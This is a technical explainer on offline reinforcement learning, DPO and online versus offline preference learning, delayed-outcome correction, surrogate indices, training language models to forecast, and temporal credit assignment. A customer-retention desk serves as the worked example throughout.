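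A pessimistic method can do well even if the log covers just one good policy instead of every possible action. Chi and colleagues measure this coverage by single-policy concentrability, which compares how often the good policy would reach each pair of situation and action with how often the log does, and takes the largest ratio. For the desk's ten monthly coin tosses, this ratio is 2 if the plan and the coin tosses leave the same number of customers wavering. The ratio is 1,024 when calculated over whole ten-month sequences instead.

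However, pessimism can't show whether an action that is rare in the record is bad. If phone calls do earn $90, the desk will learn this only by making more of them.

### Offline methods on long tasks

More data alone has not made these methods work on long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park and colleagues tested offline methods on difficult simulated tasks, using datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size. Many methods plateaued far below the best possible performance. The researchers identified the number of steps as the main cause, and shortening the chain of decisions helped substantially. This is consistent with how Q-learning works. Each target includes the error in the next value estimate, so errors can build up over many steps.

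In theoretical work, Chen and colleagues report that model-based methods, which first estimate how situations follow one another and then plan, can make the best possible use of a fixed log. Many classical methods that skip this estimate, including standard versions of Q-learning, need more data than necessary in some cases. These results concern problems with a finite list of situations and actions, so they apply more directly to the desk's 40 combinations than to a language model's replies.

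### Direct preference optimisation

Stored human comparisons have the same kind of gaps as a decision log. If raters compared only replies A and B, the data doesn't show what they would think of reply C.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on such a file without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective:

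π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β × ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × ln Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same customer, so the term with Z(x) cancels, just as the constant c(x) did. This leaves

P(B preferred to A) = σ(β × ln[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)] − β × ln[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)]).

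Training uses the same loss as for a reward model, but adjusts the policy itself. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, RLHF raised the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.68 and lowered that of A from 0.7 to 0.32. Putting these numbers into the formula gives 0.5 × (0.82 + 0.78), or 0.80, which is the original difference in scores.

DPO takes less compute than RLHF because it doesn't require generating new replies from the policy during training. With enough varied comparisons and a flexible enough policy, the two methods produce the same result.

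### What the drift penalty protects against

With gaps in the comparisons, the answers can differ. Suppose the reference policy also sends reply C, which promises a free year, 1% of the time, and no comparison includes it. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of B and A, so the following two policies fit the data equally well:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
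| **Policy 1** | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| **Policy 2** | 3.2% | 6.8% | 90% |

Here, the β in DPO's loss only determines how far the odds between A and B should move, and it doesn't penalise Policy 2. Whether training ends near Policy 1 or Policy 2 depends on how the network generalises from other comparisons and on when training stops.

Ordinary RLHF calculates its penalty from replies the current policy has just written. Policy 2 would write C nine times in ten, and its KL divergence from the reference policy would be about 3.9. With β = 0.5 the penalty is 1.9, so Policy 2 would beat Policy 1 only if the reward model scored C above about 2.9, compared with 1.2 for B. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) generalizes this argument. It proves that DPO can fail when the data cover only policies close to the reference, and attributes RLHF's protection to the penalty on fresh replies.

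*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds that DPO's result depends on how the stored replies were generated, even with an infinitely large dataset. Collecting more comparisons of the same replies therefore doesn't remove this dependence. The paper also warns that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the most capable models.

The drift penalty doesn't correct errors in the reward model, though. If the model overrates a reply by 0.5, the exact solution multiplies that reply's odds by e^(0.5/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 0.5 but about 22,000 when β = 0.05. Developers tend to choose small values of β. Li and Yan cite about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, although the effect also depends on the scale of the rewards.

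The penalty also measures distance from the reference policy, which may not have written the replies that raters compared. If the reference policy already sends the vague discount reply to half of all customers, a policy that sends it to everyone has a KL divergence of only 0.69 from the reference. The penalty would barely discourage that policy, even if no rater had ever judged the reply.

### Fixed and fresh comparisons

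Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that online training did better than offline training even without extra human judgements. They gave both methods the same stored comparisons and used the same loss function, a relative of DPO's called IPO. The offline method trained the policy directly on the stored replies. The online method first fitted a preference model to the comparisons, then used it to judge new replies from the policy during training.

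The researchers used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human raters, both to label the data and to judge the results. The policies had 770 million parameters. The researchers compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting points. Online training generally did better on all four datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), and its peak performance was also higher on each.

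Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations:

- **Coverage:** they saved every pair of replies from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. This usually helped little, although the offline policy now had the same data. On the general chat dataset, it nearly closed the gap.
- **Quality of the replies:** they gave offline training replies from a fully trained online policy. The result was only slightly better than the starting policy.
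- **Ability to tell good replies from bad:** offline policies were better than online ones at identifying the preferred reply in a stored pair, but wrote worse replies.
- **Size:** with policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap narrowed slowly but remained.

Coverage alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. The order of the data also matters, because online training keeps supplying comparisons between replies that the current policy is likely to write. A little shuffling did no harm, so the comparisons don't have to match the current policy exactly. Coverage explained more of the difference when the researchers used larger policies or replaced the loss with one that simply imitates preferred replies.

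They also noticed that offline training made the preferred replies less likely. This can happen because the loss only requires the rejected replies to lose more probability than the preferred ones. If B falls from 30% to 20% and A from 70% to 9.4%, the odds between them are the same as in Policy 1, but about 70% of the probability has moved to replies that nobody compared.

Data close to the starting policy helped offline training most. Datasets in which at least one reply in each pair came from that policy gave better results than those in which both came from policies much further along in training. For the desk, comparisons of its current model's replies would probably be more useful than comparisons of replies from a much better model.

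The choice of loss can also make fixed data more useful, though no loss can supply judgements of replies missing from the data. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) compared offline methods in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. Their bound on the policy's error gets worse when the data cover the target policy's replies poorly, and also when the loss is flat near its minimum. DPO's logistic loss flattens as the predicted difference between two replies grows. Its curvature is 0.25 when the difference is zero and about 0.007 when it is 5, so errors in large differences have little effect on the loss. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. As Agarwal and colleagues had predicted, IPO did better than DPO in a summarisation experiment.

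### The gains from fresh replies

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why repeated rounds should help. Let C measure how badly the starting policy covers the target policy's replies. Both methods need roughly C comparisons to get started. After that, an online policy moves closer to the target and writes more informative replies, while an offline learner keeps paying for the poor coverage it began with. To reach an error of ε, the numbers of comparisons grow in proportion to:

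- **Offline:** C / ε².
- **Online:** the larger of R² / ε² and C × ln(R/ε), where R limits how far the target can be from the starting policy.

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these come to 100,000 and about 3,900, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a fairly simple type of policy can represent the target, so the size of this advantage may not carry over to language models.

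In practice the advantage was real but much smaller. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, using a reward model to label pairs of replies. They measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges the replies, with a correction for length:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0% |
| Offline, three passes through the data | 41.3% |
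| Online, one round | 39.8% |
| Online, two rounds | 43.2% |
| Online, three rounds | 45.4% |

Offline training achieved more than two-thirds of the total gain. It also scored 57.2 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, compared with 55.5 for three online rounds. On a separate summarisation task, the offline policy trained for five passes on replies from the first online round. It stopped improving after the first pass and then got worse, while the online policy kept improving.

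A reward model can label new replies in minutes, so extra rounds take little time here. If people had supplied the labels, each round would have required another order to a labelling company. Kim and colleagues also designed a mixed method that in theory needs only two rounds. It takes half its data from a fixed set of replies, chosen before training to be as informative as possible.

New comparisons are useful only if they include the right replies. Li and Yan describe an optimistic algorithm that can waste thousands of rounds when choosing among three replies, one good and two equally bad. It favours the bad replies because estimates of how they compare with the good one are uncertain. But it draws both replies in each comparison from its current policy, so it keeps comparing the bad ones with each other. With a penalty weight of a tenth of the maximum reward, there is at least a 16% chance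 that this continues for 11,000 rounds. To fix this, Li and Yan compare a reply from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

### Language-model agents

The same choice arises for language models that carry out long tasks, where new attempts take more resources than new replies. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent trained without online interaction during its reinforcement learning stage. A model that had already learned from examples made several attempts at each task, and a stronger language model scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The researchers paired each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst, then trained the agent with DPO on the resulting set of about 21,000 pairs.

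DPO started from the same model that produced the attempts, so the data were close to the starting policy, as Tang and colleagues recommend. But a language model judged the attempts, and DPO treats each one as a single long reply. It has no value function, so it can't explicitly combine a good beginning from one attempt with a good ending from another. If both attempts searched the web well and only one drew a false conclusion, the comparison doesn't identify which step made the difference.

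### When preferences are no harder to learn from than rewards

Under some conditions, learning from comparisons is little harder than learning from rewards, even though a comparison seems to contain less information. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Wang, Liu and Jin proved that existing reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from preferences with little or no loss of efficiency if people's choices follow a known model such as Bradley-Terry.

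Their method estimates rewards from comparisons. The learner picks one sequence of decisions as a baseline and asks for repeated comparisons between it and each new sequence. If a new sequence is preferred in 69 of 100 comparisons, its estimated reward exceeds the baseline's by about 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.2. Using the same baseline for every sequence also removes the unknown constant. The learner then gives these estimates to an ordinary algorithm that tolerates small errors in the rewards.

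This is efficient only if the baseline is reasonably good. If a new sequence's reward is 5 higher than the baseline's, it wins 99.3% of comparisons and has about an even chance of winning all 100. If it does, the learner can't tell a difference of 5 from one of 10. Li and Yan show a similar problem in exploration, where always comparing new replies with those of a poor fixed policy can waste a very large number of rounds.

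People's preferences may also not fit any reward, for example if most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Wang, Liu and Jin also cover this case, where the goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Finding such a policy requires algorithms designed for games.

Their result assumes that the learner can try new sequences and have people compare them, so it doesn't help a desk that has only last year's file of comparisons. The desk would be no better off if the file contained rewards for the same replies instead.

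## Outcomes that arrive late

Even a desk that can try new replies has to wait six months to learn whether they worked. Recent records are misleading because some of their outcomes haven't happened yet. By the time the outcomes arrive, the desk may have new prices and new competitors, and it may have rewritten its policy several times.

### Customers who haven't bought yet

Chapelle dealt with the first problem in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), where purchases could follow an advertisement by up to a month. Suppose 10% of the people who click on an advertisement will eventually buy, and the buyers' delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days. This means that a buyer who is still waiting is equally likely to buy on any given day, however long they have waited already. The share of eventual buyers who have bought within t days is

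F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/20).

F is 0.39 after ten days and 0.78 after thirty, so people who clicked ten days ago show a purchase rate of about 3.9%, and people who clicked thirty days ago show about 7.8%. If the company switched to a new text ten days ago, a model that counts everyone who hasn't bought as a failure will rate the old text higher, even if the two are equally good.

Chapelle's correction treats "hasn't bought" as a mixture of two cases. Let p be the probability that a person ever buys, and λ the daily rate of buying among those who will, here 1/20. Someone who clicked t days ago and hasn't bought either never will, with probability 1 − p, or will buy later, with probability p × e^(−λt). The probabilities of the two kinds of record are:

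- **Bought after d days:** p × λ × e^(−λd), strictly a probability density.
- **Not bought after t days:** 1 − p + p × e^(−λt).

Training adjusts p and λ to make all the records together as probable as possible. In the full model, both depend on the characteristics of the user and the advertisement. After training, the company keeps the part that predicts purchases and discards the part that predicts delays, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains.

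In the example, a person who hasn't bought after ten days still has a 6.3% chance of buying, and after thirty days a 2.4% chance, so the older record is stronger evidence of failure. If the delays are already known, an even simpler correction is to divide the number of purchases by the sum of F(t) over all records. With 1,000 people in each group, the log contains about 117 purchases, a raw rate of just under 6%. F(t) adds up to about 1,170, and dividing 117 by 1,170 gives the correct rate of 10%.

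This removes the bias, but the estimate is still less precise because some outcomes are missing. The corrected estimate from the ten-day-old group alone has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the company had waited for every purchase.

### When the delay model is wrong

The correction depends on how the delays are distributed, not just on their mean. Suppose half of the buyers buy at once and the other half take 40 days on average, so the overall mean is still 20 days. The observed rate in the ten-day-old group is now 6.1%, and dividing by 0.39 gives an estimate of 15.5% instead of 10%. In *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) describe delays that differ between advertisers, have long tails, change over time and often fit no standard distribution. *Delayed Feedback Modeling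 for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) reports that Chapelle's model was somewhat unstable on a public dataset and suggests that the exponential assumption may be the cause.

The log must also include some old records. If the oldest click is ten days old, a 10% purchase rate with a mean delay of 20 days looks almost the same as a 20% rate with a mean delay of 46 days. In both cases, 3.9% of clicks have led to a purchase after ten days. After five days, the figures are 2.2% and 2.1%.

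A decision can also change the delay. An offer that expires soon might lead 8% of people to buy, after five days on average, while an ordinary offer eventually leads 10% to buy. After ten days, 6.9% of people have bought with the expiring offer and 3.9% with the ordinary one. The delay model has to include the type of offer, or the company will choose the expiring offer, which brings purchases forward but leads to fewer sales.

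The bias is reversed for the subscription desk. The late event is a customer leaving, so recent customers look like successes. The same formulas apply with "leaves" in place of "buys".

Companies that retrain their models continuously have used cruder methods. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes two. One is to wait a long time before using a record. The other is to enter the record as a failure immediately and add a second copy, marked as a success, if the person buys. If 100 of 1,000 clicks lead to a purchase, the second method produces 1,000 failures and 100 successes, so a model fitted to them predicts a rate of 9.1% instead of 10%. The error would be serious for an outcome as common as retention, where a true rate of 50% would appear as 33%.

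### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

None of this helps if the company's prices or customers have changed by the time the outcomes are in. For that, the desk needs an early surrogate for the late outcome. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a way to build one in 2019, which they called the surrogate index. It combines an old log, which contains the late outcome, with a new experiment, which doesn't yet:

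1. In the old log, fit a model μ(S, X) that predicts the late outcome from early measurements S and the customer's characteristics X.
2. Run the experiment just long enough to record S.
3. Use μ to predict each customer's late outcome, and compare the average predictions for the two replies.

Suppose the only early measurement is whether the customer signs in within two weeks. In the old log, 80% of customers who signed in were still subscribed after six months, compared with 30% of those who didn't. In the new experiment, 60% sign in after reply A and 50% after reply B. The index predicts retention of 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% for A and 55% for B, so after two weeks the desk can estimate that A improves six-month retention by 5 percentage points over B.

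*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions that make this estimate correct. First, the choice of reply in the experiment must be random, or at least unrelated to any unrecorded factor that affects the results. Second, surrogacy requires that the reply add nothing to the prediction of retention once the early measurements and the customer's characteristics are known. In practice, the reply must affect retention only through the early measurements. Third, comparability requires that customers with the same early measurements and characteristics have the same retention in the old log and the new experiment. A price rise between the two would probably violate this condition.

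The index also reduces noise. In the example, its predictions vary much less than actual retention, so the desk would need only about a quarter as many customers to get the same standard error. But that standard error doesn't account for the possibility that the conditions are wrong. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating for the long term* that a precise estimate that later proves wrong can badly damage trust in the method.

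### An improved surrogate and a worse outcome

Suppose the desk considers offering two free months and uses "still subscribed after one month" as its surrogate. Without the offer, 70% of customers are subscribed after one month and 60% after six, so six in seven of those who stay for the first month stay for all six. With the offer, 95% are subscribed after one month, because leaving would save them nothing, and the index predicts 81% after six. But many customers leave as soon as the bills start again, and only 55% remain after six months. The offer affected retention through the later bills, which no measurement in the first month could capture.

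Surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate. People with a lot of free time may both sign in more and stay longer, so signing in predicts retention more strongly than it affects it. If reply A contains a link that customers must sign in to read, it could produce the extra sign-ins in the earlier example without retaining any more customers. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such confounding makes the index overestimate long-term effects.

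The paper also describes how an average can hide harm. If a website has 500 loyal customers and 500 wavering ones, a change to it might lead the loyal ones to make two more visits a week and the wavering ones to make half a visit fewer. Average visits would rise by 0.75 a week. But if retention stayed at 95% among the loyal customers and fell from 50% to 44% among the wavering ones, overall retention would fall from 72.5% to 69.5%. The desk could detect this by recording who was wavering before the change and fitting the index separately for each group.

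Adding more early measurements makes surrogacy more plausible, because they can capture more of the ways a decision affects the later outcome, but it also makes the index harder to explain. The industry researchers in Sigerson's workshop generally preferred simple surrogates, partly because managers want to know why a number changed.

### Evidence from long-running experiments

That workshop brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. The exceptions were mainly changes to the quality of content, aggressive attempts to raise revenue in games, and some pricing experiments. Sigerson and colleagues give several examples:

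| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group | Views up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Higher than in the comparison group after three months |

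Any of these companies would have made the wrong choice for long-term use if it had decided based on the early result. It is hard to say how common such cases are, because companies usually end experiments early when the results are very good or very bad, so the long-running ones aren't a random sample. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

Netflix's *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), one of the larger comparisons, covered 1,098 versions from 200 A/B tests. It compared conclusions from an index built on the first 14 days with those from the effect measured at day 63, and they matched in about 95% of cases. If most versions had no clear effect, much of this agreement comes from both methods finding nothing. The index found only about two-thirds to four-fifths of the versions that would have been approved based on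 the 63-day results. The researchers still judged it worthwhile because shorter tests let the company try more ideas. Their surrogate was an early measurement of the outcome itself, which the workshop's participants said is often hard to beat.

The size of an effect changes over time more often than its sign does. In a 21-month experiment, the internet radio service Pandora varied how many advertisements listeners heard. According to Sigerson and colleagues, effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. When compared with the experiment's results, many methods that use only observational data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and some got the sign wrong.

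The closest case to the subscription desk is *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which used a surrogate index to decide which newspaper subscribers should receive discounts. The researchers then measured actual revenue over 18 months. From the second month onwards, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy trained to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did no detectably better than the newspaper's existing policy. The researchers caution that their comparison of the index's policy with one trained on actual 18-month revenue had little statistical power.

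Workshop participants preferred surrogates learned from many past experiments to those learned from ordinary logs. But if one version in an experiment happens to get more enthusiastic users, both its early and its late results will look good. Across many experiments, the early effect will then seem to predict the late one even if no version had any effect. One solution is to split each experiment's users at random and take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other, so that the same chance differences between users don't affect both. Netflix used related methods to check a new early metric on 123 past tests. It then adopted the metric and had computed it for 257 tests by the time it published *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025).

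### Learning from events that are already over

A developer training a language model to forecast can avoid waiting for outcomes by using past events that occurred after the model's training data end. The training data don't include the results, but the developer can look them up. The developer gives the model a question about an event and news articles from before it, asks for a probability, and computes a reward from what happened.

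Such a record is also more informative than a line in the desk's log. The forecast didn't affect the event, so the outcome can be used to score any probability the model might have given. The model can therefore try new forecasts on old questions.

The reward has to favour honest probabilities. A common choice is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.30. A reward based only on being right would give the same score to a confident guess as to a cautious one, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary training with this kind of reward makes models' confidence less reliable.

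Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and about 100,000 generated questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the larger Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news. In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

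| Model and test questions | Brier score before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model, 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B, 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B, 500 generated from news | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |

Qwen3-32B had a lot of room to improve, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The trained 14B model, whose figures come from averaging seven forecasts per question, did better than OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but clearly worse than Polymarket's prices (0.151).

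The way a training algorithm scales rewards can also push forecasts toward extremes. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model tries forecasts of 0.90 and 0.96. The 0.96 forecast scores 0.008 better if the event happens and 0.112 worse if it doesn't, so 0.90 is better on average. GRPO, a standard algorithm, divides the differences on each question by their standard deviation, which makes the small gain count as much as the large loss. Training then favors 0.96 nine times in ten. In the 2025 experiments, standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and removing the division reduced this to 7.9%.

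Questions without a yes-or-no answer raise another difficulty, because the model has to come up with an answer as well as estimate the chance that it is right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, adapted the Brier score so that a forecaster that reports its true chance c of being right expects a reward of c². A guess with a 10% chance earns 0.01 on average, so the model learned to answer "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding 1 for each correct answer raised the expected reward for such a guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this reward got a better Brier score than OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model on 302 questions from May to August 2025.

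The choice of scoring rule seems to matter less than training with one at all. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several rules on 965 new questions, and every trained version had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the original model. Training on the Brier score gave the lowest Brier score, and training on the logarithm of the probability gave the lowest calibration error.

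### Leaked answers

A past event is useful only if the model can't find out the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the outcome can leak. Choosing only questions with known answers can give the answer away. For example, a test in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model given the test date could infer that the answer must be no if it is already known. Developers' stated cut-off dates for training data are also unreliable, so the model may have been trained on text that reports the outcome.

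Search engines are another source of leaks, because websites update old pages without changing the date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions each and found that leaks were widespread and made the model appear substantially more accurate. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem either, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something.

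Even a partial leak distorts the score. Suppose that without the leak, the forecast for an event that happened would have been 0.6, with a Brier score of 0.16. If a hint moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the score improves to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive the general result that half of the leaked information gives three-quarters of the full benefit.

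Zhang and Stadie also show that a common check for leaks is uninformative. Developers often compare a model's scores before and after its cut-off date, and suspect a leak if the earlier ones are better. But a model can also score better on earlier questions because it legitimately knows more about the period close to the cut-off. When Zhang and Stadie divided questions that had all resolved after the cut-off into earlier and later ones, four of five leading models still did significantly better on the earlier ones. They recommend looking for a sudden jump exactly at the cut-off, or comparing the model with one whose training data ended before the test period.

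Leaks in training data can harm the model as well as inflate its results. Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles and found that over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. Training without removing these questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer instead of reasoning about the event. After filtering, 52,183 of about 745,000 questions remained. For retrieval, they used stored monthly copies of the news and excluded anything from the last month before each question resolved. *FutureSim* (2026) similarly uses a fixed collection of articles to replay events, after its developers tried and failed to use search engines' date filters.

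The surest protection is to ask about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, but then training has to wait for those outcomes. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe a system that is trained this way, forecasting open questions and receiving its reward when they resolve. They also warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise it, for example by crediting a poor argument that happened to point to the correct outcome.

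### Forecasters in 2026

On live questions, AI systems have nearly caught up with professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times.

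These results provide little evidence about training on resolved questions, because the leading systems have mostly combined general models with better information. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* notes that, as far as its authors know, those models had no special training for forecasting. So far the main advantage of training models to forecast may be lower cost. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* described a small trained model that was about as accurate as Fable 5.2 on a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. That comparison used 200 questions and comes from the model's developers.

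### A judge's prediction as the surrogate

The desk could also ask an experienced person to estimate how likely a customer is to be subscribed in six months after each reply. This forecast is a surrogate available immediately, even for replies the desk has never sent. The desk can later check the forecast against whether customers are subscribed, which it can't do with an ordinary preference between replies.

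Good calibration isn't enough to validate a judge's forecasts. In the earlier customer example, a discount raises retention from 80% to 90% among heavy users and from 40% to 50% among light ones. If a coin flip decides who gets the discount, a judge who always predicts 85% for heavy users and 45% for light ones will be perfectly calibrated within each group. But these forecasts show no effect from the discount, so they are useless for choosing a reply.

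The desk needs to check the predicted difference in retention between replies. It could run several randomised tests and, before any outcomes arrive, have judges forecast retention under both replies for the same customers. Six months later, it could compare the predicted differences with the real ones. Using the same customers for both forecasts keeps chance differences between the groups from making the judges look more accurate than they are.

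With 1,000 customers, each test measures the real difference with a standard error of about 3 points, so a single test can't reliably show whether a judge who predicts a gain of 4 points is more accurate than one who predicts 8. Ten tests would measure how much judges overestimate gains on average, to within about 1 point. The desk should also check whether the judges' predictions are more accurate than predictions based on one-month retention, which takes almost no effort to measure.

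The tests have to include replies that could mislead a judge, such as the vague discount offer. Judges who rate plainly worded replies accurately may still overrate the vague offer, as raters in the simulated shops did when they rated replies before learning the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues found a similar limit for numerical surrogates, which generally work well only for experiments like those used to build them.

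Human judgement may be most useful where the past is a poor guide. Workshop participants thought it right for managers to adjust a surrogate's estimate when they know how a new experiment differs from earlier ones. If the desk has just raised its prices, a judge can account for that the same day, but an index fitted to last year's log can't. The desk still has to wait six months to find out whether the adjustment was accurate.

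## Dividing one outcome among many decisions

The six-month result often applies to a whole conversation in which the desk sent several messages. Credit assignment means working out how much each of those decisions contributed to the result.

Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, described the problem for programs that play games or write other programs. Winning a game of chess might involve a million internal decisions, but the program gets only one result to learn from. It could give each decision a millionth of the credit, but Minsky thought this would work only if the decisions were fairly independent, and that machines with such independent decisions were weak problem solvers. His example of failure was Friedberg's system, which tried to write 64-instruction programs for a simple simulated computer. Whenever a random program worked, the system made each of that program's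 instructions more likely to appear in the same place again. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky's explanation was that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions, since a single instruction achieves little without the right ones around it.

*Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, 1984) studies how to divide an outcome among decisions made one after another, which is the version of the problem the desk faces.

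### Six messages and one outcome

Suppose the desk sends six messages to a customer who wants to cancel. A model fitted to old conversations estimates the chance that the customer will still be subscribed in six months. The estimate starts at 0.60, and the desk updates it after the customer answers each of the first five messages. The customer stays, so the final value is 1.

| Message | Chance of staying afterwards | Equal credit | Credit by change in value |
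|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks why the customer is leaving | 0.62 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| 2. Pastes in the refund policy, which the customer hadn't asked about | 0.40 | +0.07 | −0.22 |
| 3. Apologises and asks about the price | 0.45 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 4. Offers 30% off for three months and says when the price goes back up | 0.75 | +0.07 | +0.30 |
| 5. Explains how to accept the offer | 0.74 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
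| 6. Confirms the new price | 1 (the outcome) | +0.07 | +0.26 |

Apart from rounding, both credit columns add up to 0.40, the difference between the outcome and the initial estimate. For the changes in value, this is because every estimate in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(0.62 − 0.60) + (0.40 − 0.62) + … + (1 − 0.74) = 1 − 0.60.

Equal credit rewards the pasted refund policy as much as the discount. This error averages out over many conversations, because those with the pasted policy end badly more often, but that takes a lot of data. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a fall in retention from 62% to 40% takes about 77 conversations with the pasted policy and 77 without. Detecting a two-point gain from a better first message takes about 9,300 conversations with the better message and 9,300 without.

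Credit by change in value singles out the second message within one conversation. But the last message's +0.26 may be luck, since the customer could have lost a job or moved abroad in the six months that followed. If the customer had left, the same message would have received −0.74, and the credit for the other five would be unchanged. If 0.74 was the right estimate and the sixth message made no difference, its credit averages zero (0.74 × 0.26 − 0.26 × 0.74 = 0). The desk could separate the message's effect from luck by making another estimate immediately after sending it. If that estimate were 0.76, the message would get +0.02, and no message would get the remaining +0.24.

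The other changes can mislead too. The customer might have mentioned a new subscription with a competitor when answering the second message, which would lower the estimate regardless of what the desk had just written. The model's estimates also come from old conversations, so they can be confounded. If staff mostly paste the refund policy when a customer is already angry, part of the −0.22 is due to the anger.

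### Learning from the next prediction

The conventional way to learn such estimates is to compare each one with the final outcome. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed temporal-difference learning, which instead compares each estimate with the next one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday in Monday's forecast and 75% in Tuesday's. Temporal-difference learning raises the forecast for days like Monday on Tuesday, whereas the conventional method can't adjust it until Saturday.

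The two methods are closely related. If P_t is the estimate at step t, m is the last step with an estimate and z is the outcome, then

z − P_t = sum over k from t to m of (P_(k+1) − P_k), with P_(m+1) = z.

The left side is the error that the conventional method corrects. The right side splits it into changes that a program can use as they occur. In Sutton's family of methods, TD(λ), a change affects the estimate made j steps before it with weight λ^j, where λ is between 0 and 1. Take the estimate of 0.62 after the first message, and a learning rate of 0.1:

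- **λ = 1:** all later changes count fully, so the estimate moves towards the outcome, to 0.658.
- **λ = 0.5:** later changes count less and less, and the estimate falls to 0.610.
- **λ = 0:** only the next change counts, so the estimate moves towards 0.40, to 0.598.

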